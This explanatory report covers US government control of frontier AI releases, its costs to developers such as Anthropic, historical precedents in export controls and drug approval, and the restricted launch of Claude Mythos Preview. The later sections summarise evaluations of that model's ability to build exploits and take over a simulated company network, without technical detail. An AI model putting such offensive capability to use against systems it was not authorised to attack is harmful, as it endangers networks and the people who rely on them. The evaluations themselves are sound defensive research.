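# Government control of frontier AI releases: effects on US developers and their valuations

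## Release controls and company value: the basics

Government control of AI releases is the use of law or official pressure to influence whether, when and to whom a company supplies a new AI model. In 2026 the United States government went from testing models with their developers' consent to ordering one company, Anthropic, to take two models offline. That raised the question of whether such control slows American developers, lowers what investors will pay for them and delays their stock market listings. Some fears about control are political and others are financial. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, an essay for the free-market James Madison Institute, warned that a government standing between a developer and its revenue can extract concessions, first on safety and later on speech. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic’s Biggest Competitive Advantage Just Became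 a Huge Liability*, told investors that the price of the coming AI listings might depend more on policy than on innovation. Supporters of control worry about the models themselves, above all their use in breaking into computer systems. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, proposed mandatory vetting that would keep any model that fails off the market.

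### How a frontier model earns money

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer sells access in three ways. Individuals and offices pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot. Businesses connect their own software to the model and pay for each token, or word fragment, that it reads or writes. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google resell access to their own customers.

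Unusually clear figures are available for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it published a stock market prospectus in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the prospectus that revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the first-half 2026 revenue came from enterprise customers who pay by use. Much of that revenue could disappear quickly, since many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

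In the same six months, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models and $2.4 billion on serving its paying customers. Serving them cost about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. A developer with costs like these spends most of its money before launch and earns it back through the margin on each sale.

That margin is widest while no rival has an equally good model. A customer with a hard task has nowhere else to take it, so the developer can charge well above the cost of serving it. Once a rival catches up, the customer can switch quickly, and the developer has to cut its prices or lose the business. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Revenue grew 45% over the previous quarter, to $16.8 billion, after growing about 144% the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus,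 Mowshowitz (2026) linked the slowdown to Claude models that users disliked and to an impressive rival model from OpenAI, but also mentioned a problem over data retention and a possible seasonal dip.

A delayed release can shorten the period when a model earns the most. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a six-month lead over its rivals and earns $1 billion a month during the lead and $400 million a month afterwards. If the US government delays the model by a month and rivals release on schedule, the lead shrinks to five months and the developer loses $1 billion. If the government also delays every rival by a month, the lead still lasts six months and the income arrives a month later. Delaying every rival is hard to arrange because the US government doesn't control foreign developers' releases.

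### From voluntary testing to withdrawal

A release regime is the set of rules or practices by which a government influences releases. Its mildest form is voluntary testing. In the United States, the tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards would hide. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Under this arrangement, a developer keeps its release date and loses very little time, but gives up some secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026)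 noted that participants in a similar voluntary scheme may face probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that government systems holding such details could attract hackers.

A review window is a fixed period before release in which the government may test a model, with or without the power to block its release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day window. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a stricter design, in which CAISI must evaluate each model but cannot block it, and the developer may release the model if CAISI misses its deadline. This design delays the developer by a known amount of time, which it can include in its launch plans. The deadline also weakens the review, because an understaffed agency will let models through unexamined.

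In a staged release, the developer supplies the model to a selected group first and to everyone else later. Sexton would start with the defenders of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. The developer still earns revenue from this first group, and may earn a good deal if the members are large firms. But it forgoes subscriptions and metered use from everyone else during this stage, and some of those customers will sign up with a competitor in the meantime. If the stage has no published end date, the sales team also cannot tell waiting customers when to expect the model.

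Under a pre-approval rule, a developer may not release a model until the government consents. The developer again loses time, but how much is unknown. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) contrasted model development cycles of months with the five to nine years the Federal Aviation Administration takes to review the safety of new aircraft. The comparison shows how slow an American regulator can be, but it is a poor forecast for AI because a statute could set a deadline. Whether the agency met that deadline would depend largely on its budget. CAISI has $15 million a year, and Sexton, who concedes that agencies can take years over decisions, wants Congress to provide at least $100 million.

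Loesel would oppose pre-approval even if the agency worked quickly, expecting any American checkpoint to turn into a licensing system, as China's did. China began in 2022 by requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for public generative AI services. Regulators then withheld approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety. Loesel would therefore keep testing voluntary. Sexton also distrusts case-by-case decisions by the White House, but argues that the executive branch already exercises an informal veto, which Congress should replace with a process that has published criteria and reversible, time-limited decisions. Much depends on whether a statute would restrain officials or give them more effective control over releases, and the Chinese case can't resolve that question for a country with independent courts.

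The last and strongest form of control is an order to withdraw a model already on sale. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, records that the American directive of June 2026 came three days after the launch of Anthropic's Fable 5. Such an order cuts off revenue the developer is already earning and leaves customers who have built products on the model without it. It also makes future sales less certain, because every later launch carries the same risk and cautious businesses may keep a second supplier ready.

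A legally stronger control does not always cost a developer more. Withdrawing a model for a week may cost less than waiting six months for pre-approval. A control's official label also does not settle which form it takes. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the executive branch had acquired the equivalent of a licensing regime once it decided what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them.

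### What a valuation measures

A valuation is the total value investors place on a company, in a private funding round or on the stock market. The usual way to reason about it is to estimate the company's profits in each future year, convert each into a value today, and add them up:

V = Σ CF_t / (1 + r)^t

CF_t is the cash flow in year t, the cash left for investors after the company has paid its costs and made its investments. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return investors require. Dividing by (1 + r)^t accounts for the lower value of later cash. A dollar due in three years is worth less than a dollar now because someone could invest a smaller sum today and have a dollar by then.

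Analysts prefer cash flow to reported profit because the two can differ widely. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Rijo attributes $72.4 billion of that to a change in the book value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which took no cash out of the company. Mowshowitz put its cash flow for the same period at positive $3.9 billion.

Suppose a company will produce $10 billion in cash next year, $20 billion the year after and $30 billion in the third year, and then close. At a discount rate of 10%, those sums are worth $9.09 billion, $16.53 billion and $22.54 billion today, for a total of $48.16 billion. If investors become nervous and ask for 15%, the company's value drops to $43.54 billion, almost 10% less, although its expected cash has not changed. The third year's cash loses about 12% of its present value, and the first year's only about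 4%. Frontier developers are exposed to this effect because most of their expected profit lies years ahead. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed only one profitable quarter, the second quarter of 2026, when it had operating income of $974 million.

Release controls can affect two parts of the formula, the cash flows and the discount rate, r. Losing customers lowers the cash flows, and delays lower or postpone them by an amount that became openly disputed in late June 2026. Uncertainty can affect either part. Investors may demand a higher r if they think government intervention threatens the whole industry. But shareholders can offset the risk of an order against a single company by also owning the rivals that would gain its customers, so standard finance theory includes that risk in the expected cash flows instead. In the example, a 10% chance that an order wipes out the second year's cash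 lowers the expected figure from $20 billion to $18 billion, and the valuation by $1.65 billion, or about 3%.

### Why the date of a listing matters

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. In the United States, the company must disclose its finances and risks in a prospectus, known as Form S-1, and it may not sell shares until its registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, takes effect. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft, which gave it the option to list after the SEC's review if market conditions allowed. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), followed on October 26 with the price and number of shares still blank. Anthropic and some existing shareholders planned to sell shares, but Anthropic would receive money only from the new shares it sold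 itself.

A company's valuation when it sells shares determines how large a stake it must sell to raise a given sum. For example, a developer that wants $50 billion sells 5% of its shares at a valuation of $1 trillion and 6.25% at $800 billion. If unfavorable policy news lowers the valuation just before the sale, the existing owners are left with a permanently smaller share of the company, even if the policy is later reversed. Delaying the sale is also risky. When Anthropic submitted its draft IPO filing ahead of OpenAI, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* cited analysts who thought that being first could be decisive, because investors might lack the appetite for two huge AI offerings at once. Release policy was a consideration from the start, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed the possibility that companies would have to share new models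 with the government before release.

A developer's need for the money depends on its commitments to suppliers. Kahn reported that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, and to as much as $750 billion including chip leases. It owes much of this regardless of how much its customers use. At the end of June 2026, it held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The payments are spread over many years, so Anthropic could have delayed its listing by several months without running short. A company with similar commitments and smaller reserves would be less able to wait.

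### American policy before April 2026

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was the first federal attempt to oversee frontier models. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to require companies building the most powerful general models to report their training plans, protections against theft, ownership of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws). These rules gave the government information but no power to block a release. Until the Commerce Department set more precise criteria, they applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order's definition of a dangerous model already included one that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities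 automatically, even if the model had safeguards.

The AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, then signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes how the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements in return. The agreements did not cover other frontier developers and, as the Congressional Research Service observed, did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

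In its last week, the Biden administration turned to a stronger tool, export controls, which legally limit the supply of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tightened the existing limits on advanced chips. It also added a control on the weights, or trained parameters, of certain advanced closed models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, notes an exception for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

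President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025. The Diffusion Rule lasted until May 13, two days before companies had to comply with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. But it still controlled chip exports, and the same day it issued new guidance against diverting chips to China.

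On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad. In January 2026, the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026) described CAISI as a hub of technical expertise that tests the most advanced American and foreign models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not sign testing agreements with it until May 2026.

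## The 1990s to 2025: what earlier controls did to the firms under them

Before June 2026 the US government had never ordered an AI model off the market, so most of the evidence on what such control costs a company comes from other industries. Through most of the 1990s the government restricted foreign sales of encryption software, and it later tightened the rules on communications satellites and on technology for Chinese companies. Since 1962 it has kept new drugs off the market until their makers prove they work. Researchers have estimated the damage in each case, but almost every estimate is in dispute. Regulated companies have a reason to exaggerate their losses, and sales may fall after a new rule for other reasons.

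### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. People usually measured its strength by the length of the key in bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. For many years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the State Department blocked general exports of products with keys longer than 40 bits, with exceptions for banking and for American companies' subsidiaries. That left foreign customers with little protection, since by January 1997 an attacker could break a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work, but in 1998 a digital rights group showed it could break one for less than $250,000.

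Americans could legally use encryption of any strength at home. But most companies did not want the expense of making a separate version for export, so the export limit also weakened the products they sold to Americans. The Clinton administration used the limit to promote key recovery, in which a third party holds a spare key that law enforcement can obtain. From December 1996, companies could export encryption products of any strength if they included key recovery. They could export 56-bit products without it only while developing a key recovery system, under six-month licenses that the government would not renew if the work stalled.

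The industry warned that foreign customers would buy elsewhere. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted that the policy would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. The total included lost sales of encryption products, but much of it would have fallen on companies that sold none, through slower growth in industries that relied on encryption, missed savings for businesses and indirect effects across the economy.

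Some observers doubted the figure at once. McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, circulated a news item comparing the institute's numbers with a government estimate. The institute estimated that mandatory key escrow, an earlier name for key recovery, would add $44 billion over five years, or nearly $9 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office had put the cost to consumers at $200 million to $2 billion a year.

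A 1997 survey found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries, against 963 American ones, and a 1999 study found more than 800 from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. These counts overstate the competition because they give a program with a handful of users the same weight as a market leader. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a 128-bit program, is better evidence of foreign competition. Its American owner, Network Associates, could not export the software, but anyone could export a printed book that described it. The company arranged for a Swiss firm to build its own version from the book, and a Dutch firm sold the result under the PGP name.

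In January 2000 the administration let companies export encryption of almost any strength without key recovery. The forecast had assumed that the old policy would last until 2002, so nobody could check it against events, but it may still have helped change the policy. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed former officials, executives and campaigners and concluded that the government gave up key escrow mainly because of the industry's warning about lost foreign markets. Stewart Baker, formerly the top lawyer at the National Security Agency, told them that "nobody looked too closely" at the warning. Only about a fifth of the 55 people they approached agreed to take part, and one former agency official thought court rulings against the export rules mattered more. Still, the interviews are some reason to be cautious about industry forecasts, which can change a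 policy before anyone has tested them.

### Satellites under arms export rules

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. Engineers from the American satellite companies Loral and Hughes reviewed China's investigation of the failure, and the Defense Department later concluded that they had very likely led China to the true cause. Congress feared that such help could improve Chinese missiles. In March 1999 it moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons. The State Department then controlled every stage of American manufacturers' foreign sales, from marketing to delivery.

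An early study by a research firm and the Satellite Industry Association, the manufacturers' own lobby, found that the American share of the world market fell by 30 percentage points in 2000, to 45% (Los Angeles Times, *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*). Orders at California's manufacturers, which dominated the industry, fell from 16 in 1998 to 13 in 2000, while European orders rose from 6 to 16. California's three lost orders cannot account for most of Europe's gain. The State Department blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites as well as the rules.

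The government then ran its own study. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) used a mandatory survey that 202 of 274 space companies and business units answered, along with launch and revenue records. The size of the American decline depended heavily on the measure:

| Measure of the American share | Before the change | After the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
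| World market, as the industry counted it | 75% | 45% (2000) | Los Angeles Times |
| Revenue from building satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Commercial communications satellites launched into geostationary orbit | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |

Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are the best guide to a manufacturer's competitiveness because they require the most money and technology. The other measures also count large constellations of smaller satellites, such as Iridium's, which American companies mostly built and launched in the late 1990s. The American share on those measures would have dropped after those launches ended, whatever the export rules.

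Companies in the survey also reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, equal to about 17% of their foreign sales and 1% of their total revenue. The State Department denied fewer than 1% of license applications in those years, and companies blamed the losses mainly on slow processing. The average wait for permission to share technical information had grown to more than three months.

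A second government survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), estimated somewhat smaller losses, of between $988 million and $2 billion from 2009 to 2012. Of the 995 organizations that exported under the controls, 35% reported losing sales, mostly worth less than $2 million each. Many also described slower damage, as foreign customers redesigned their products to avoid American parts. One medium-sized company complained that the rules had created a global network of competitors.

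Both surveys rely on companies' own judgment. A company knows which orders it lost but not always why, and the respondents wanted looser rules. Even so, they reported much smaller losses than their lobbyists did. The Aerospace Industries Association estimated that the United States lost $21 billion in satellite manufacturing revenue between 1999 and 2009, according to Breaking Defense. That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the annual average that companies reported to the government for 2003 to 2006.

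Lost sales also overstate the harm to the economy and to shareholders. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains that the economy loses the gain from trade, which is usually a fraction of the lost sales. Shareholders lose the profit the company would have made on those sales.

The most thorough challenge to the industry's account came after the government had loosened the rules. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed out that the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue had nearly recovered by 2009. In 2013 it reached 69%, higher than before satellites were placed under the arms rules, which still applied to them. The steepest fall had come just after the dot-com crash, when Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt and another American company canceled a large constellation. European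 satellites advertised as "ITAR-free", meaning free of controlled American parts, had almost vanished from the market by 2014, and the best-selling model turned out to contain American parts.

Hoffner also found a problem with timing, because manufacturers record the revenue from a satellite in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the sale. Many satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 were therefore sold before the rules changed. On the geostationary measure, the American share had already fallen from 72% to 66% in those years. It fell by only four more points in 2002–06, when most of the satellites launched had been sold under the new rules. The telecommunications slump and Europe's investment in space probably also explain some of those four points.

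No study has separated these causes, and Hoffner conceded that the American share might have recovered further without the rules. The rules probably cost American manufacturers hundreds of millions of dollars a year in foreign sales but did not permanently end their lead. The American share peaked in 2013, two years after William Reinsch, a former head of export administration, told Via Satellite, "This is market share that is permanently lost" (*Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*, 2011). In November 2014 the government returned most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's rules but kept the ban on sales to China.

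### Suppliers to Chinese technology companies

Share prices offer a way around companies' own reports, because investors lose money if they overestimate or underestimate the damage. An event study uses share prices to estimate how a piece of news changed a company's value. The researcher first works out how the share normally moves with the market, using data from well before the news. This gives an expected return, E(R), for each day around the announcement. The abnormal return, AR, is the difference between the actual return, R, and the expected one:

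AR_t = R_t − E(R_t)

Adding up the daily abnormal returns gives the cumulative abnormal return, which also captures news that leaks early or takes investors several days to absorb.

Suppose a company's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. On the day the government restricts its exports, the market rises 1% and the shares fall 2%. The abnormal return is −3.2%, so if the company was worth $10 billion, the news cost its shareholders about $320 million. The method measures only the effect of surprises, so a restriction that investors already expected will seem harmless. It also requires publicly traded shares, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had in June 2026.

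A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024; first titled *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*), applied this method to American companies that supply China. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's main list of foreign organizations that it considers a security risk. American companies need a license to sell controlled technology to anyone on it, and the department usually refuses to grant one. The department added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in May 2019 and later added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

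The researchers found 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when a customer of a publicly traded American supplier was added to one of these lists. The 156 suppliers involved were mostly makers of electronics and industrial machinery. Their shares showed no significant abnormal movement in the ten days before the addition was announced. In the 20 days after the announcement, they lost 2.5% on average relative to expectations, with most of the drop in the first few days.

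For the average supplier, a 2.5% fall meant $857 million in lost market value. Multiplying by 156 suppliers gives the headline total of $130 billion. This total is rougher than the percentage because it assumes that the largest suppliers fell by about the same percentage as the smaller ones, and a few of them account for much of the dollar value. But it counts each supplier only once, although some were affected by several announcements.

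Crosignani and colleagues also compared the suppliers' accounts with those of similar American companies that exported to China but had no listed customers. Over the following three years, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%, their workforce by 6.6%, and their operating profit by a quarter of its usual level. They also pulled back from unlisted Chinese customers, perhaps because they feared further restrictions or illegal resale, and they found no new customers at home or in allied countries to replace the ones they lost. The listed Chinese companies adapted faster by finding new Chinese suppliers and buying more from foreign companies outside the American rules.

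A loss of a quarter of operating profit is compatible with a loss of only 2.5% of market value if investors expected the damage to be temporary. For example, if a hypothetical company worth 20 times its annual profit loses a quarter of that profit for three years, the total loss is three-quarters of one year's profit, or 3.75% of the company's value. The suppliers' investment spending also did not fall significantly, which is consistent with little change in their long-term prospects. A control can therefore sharply reduce a company's profit for a few years but reduce its valuation only slightly.

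The comparison with similar exporters makes it unlikely that the trade war of 2018 and 2019 explains the results, since its tariffs hit both groups. For the accounting figures, however, the researchers left out 17 suppliers whose largest share price drop came with the listing of a later customer rather than the first, and this choice favors a finding of harm. With those suppliers included, the results pointed the same way but were less precise. The study also measures only costs, and a restriction that lowers suppliers' value by $130 billion may still be worthwhile if it does enough for national security.

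A follow-up study, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, 2025), found that owning other companies only partly protects shareholders from this kind of risk. American mutual funds that held the affected suppliers became more volatile and earned lower returns, and export controls could hurt even broadly diversified funds. Fund managers then sold shares in companies that exported to China. These findings make it more plausible that investors raised the discount rate they apply to such companies, but do not prove it.

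### Drug approval and the price of delay

Drug regulation is the closest American precedent for pre-approval. A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, and let them start selling it unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) blocked it within a review period, normally 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress also required companies to prove that a drug worked. It ended automatic approval too, so companies had to wait for the FDA's consent.

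Companies then went from introducing about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman made the first full attempt to weigh the law's costs against its benefits. He estimated what consumers gained when the law kept ineffective drugs off the market and compared it with what they lost when effective drugs never arrived, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research center at the University of Chicago, where Peltzman later worked.

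Peltzman concluded that the law had done more harm than good. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in a libertarian magazine, he found that it had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the proportion of new drugs that did not work. He estimated that weaker competition cost consumers another $50 million a year in higher prices, and put the net cost in avoidable sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year.

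The policy world gave such studies an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a 1977 essay in the archive of the Cato Institute, another libertarian organization. Critics argued that the decline had begun before the law took effect and that other countries had seen a similar one. If so, drug companies may have been running out of easy discoveries. Economists later tested this by comparing the United States with Britain, where the 1962 law did not apply. New drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries, but further in the United States. The law probably caused part of the American decline, though less of it than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

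A simple count also gives every drug equal weight, so it overstates what patients lost if the law mainly discouraged minor variations on existing medicines. The benefits are even harder to measure, because nobody can observe the disasters that a stricter regulator prevented.

More recent evidence comes from cases where the regulator sped up. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, links easier approval of generic drugs after 2017 to more competition and lower prices, with a gain to consumers that outweighed the loss of some innovation. It also credits the rapid approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 with very large net benefits. Months mattered for the vaccines because people were dying while they waited, so a faster review of a minor drug would be worth much less.

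Drug companies have also paid for faster reviews. In 2007 Congress created the priority review voucher, a reward for developing drugs for neglected tropical diseases, and it later added rare childhood diseases. The holder can use the voucher to have the FDA aim to review another drug in about six months instead of ten, or sell it to another company. In 2014 Regeneron and Sanofi paid BioMarin $67.5 million for one. They used it for a cholesterol drug, Praluent, which won approval in July 2015, about a month before a rival from Amgen that had applied first. AbbVie paid $350 million for a voucher in 2015, but most later ones sold for closer to $100 million.

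At $100 million for four months, each month of earlier review costs about $25 million. A sensible buyer pays no more than it expects to gain, so each month is worth at least that much to the buyer, and perhaps far more for a drug with very large sales. Prices also depend on how many vouchers are for sale. A voucher only speeds up the review; the drug must still pass the same tests, and the FDA may still reject it. The price therefore excludes the cost of running trials, which was central to Peltzman's argument.

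### How far these cases apply to AI

A month of delay probably costs an AI developer a larger part of a product's earnings than it costs a drug company or a satellite maker. Suppose a drug has ten years of profitable sales and a frontier model has a six-month lead over its rivals. A three-month delay would take 2.5% of the drug's selling time but half of the model's lead. American law also lets drug companies recover some of the patent time they lose to testing and review, but AI developers have no equivalent.

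The same short cycle helps a developer recover, because it can compete again with its next model a few months later. A satellite manufacturer that loses an order may wait much longer for another chance with that customer, since a satellite can stay in service for 15 years. A delay that affects several models in a row is riskier for an AI developer, because it gives customers time to build their products around a rival's model.

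Each dollar of lost sales reduces an AI developer's profit more than a manufacturer's. A manufacturer that loses an order saves the cost of making the goods, but an AI developer saves only the cost of running the model for that customer, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in Anthropic's case. The gap between lost sales and lost profit, which makes the satellite industry's figures look too high, is therefore much smaller for AI.

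Whether a control works also depends on how easily the product can be copied. American export rules could not stop PGP from spreading, because anyone who had a copy could make another. Open-weight models are hard to control for the same reason. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's, stay on computers that the developer controls, so the government can enforce a delay or a withdrawal by giving orders to one company. That makes control of closed models more effective than control of encryption was, and potentially more costly for the developer.

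How much a control helps foreign competitors depends on which companies it covers. Export controls restrict American sellers but not most of their foreign rivals, so European satellite makers and Chinese electronics suppliers could take sales that American firms lost. Drug approval covers every company that sells in the United States, wherever it is based, so American drugmakers did not lose their home market to foreign firms that had skipped the review. A pre-approval rule for all AI models sold in the United States could give developers similar protection at home, if officials could enforce it against foreign models that anyone can download. Abroad, American developers would still compete with firms, including Chinese ones, that did not have to wait for approval.

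Peltzman's case against strict approval is weakest for models that can help attackers. A drug that doesn't work mainly harms the patient who takes it, and patients and doctors have good reason to stop using it. A criminal who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers harms people who never bought the model, and will keep using it because it works. Neither the developer nor its customer bears most of that damage, so they have too little financial reason to prevent it. This strengthens the argument for some control, but it does not show that a government review would catch the dangerous models.

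Controls can also harm third parties. The export limits of the 1990s left ordinary users of American software with weaker encryption, including many in the United States, whom the rules were not meant to affect. Delaying an AI model that is good at finding software flaws could similarly leave users less secure, because the people who fix those flaws would have to wait for it too.

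## April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and the case for controlled release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, mainly so they could fix the software they build or maintain. No government had ordered Anthropic to restrict the model, but the think tank IAPS argued in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that policymakers should treat Mythos, and the trend behind it, as an urgent national security risk.

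### Anthropic's restricted launch

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the program, listed eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The program later grew by about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

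Anthropic hoped to sell models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block dangerous requests. Until then, it gave up sales of its best model to customers outside the program. Its revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, but it might have grown faster if Mythos Preview had been available to everyone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and risks, attributes the decision to restrict the release of Claude Mythos Preview largely to the model's cyber skills. It adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. The public was therefore relying on one company's judgment, and a competitor with a similar model could have decided differently.

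### How large the jump was

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner would forbid. Most of the evidence for a sudden improvement is about building exploits.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether the model could turn flaws in the Firefox browser, found by the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, into working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of the browser's normal protections, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had already fixed. Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models after Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test.

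*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results from two academic benchmarks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained the ability to run any code it chose in 21 of 41 cases. No other model did so in any case with the same setup. On ExploitGym, it succeeded in 157 of 898 cases within a two-hour limit, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The ExploitGym tests ran with some security protections switched off, so they are a better measure of skill than of danger to a well-run system.

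The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that can be taken over in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the exercise, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which completed the same exercise in six of ten attempts and a second exercise, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

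AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network at the start. The network had no staff watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were equal, partly because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

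Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Among 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also funded a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage was probably in judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms.

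Defenders can already look for flaws with generally available models, while an attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit. If Epoch AI is right, general release in April would have helped attackers more than defenders.

### Finding flaws faster than owners can fix them

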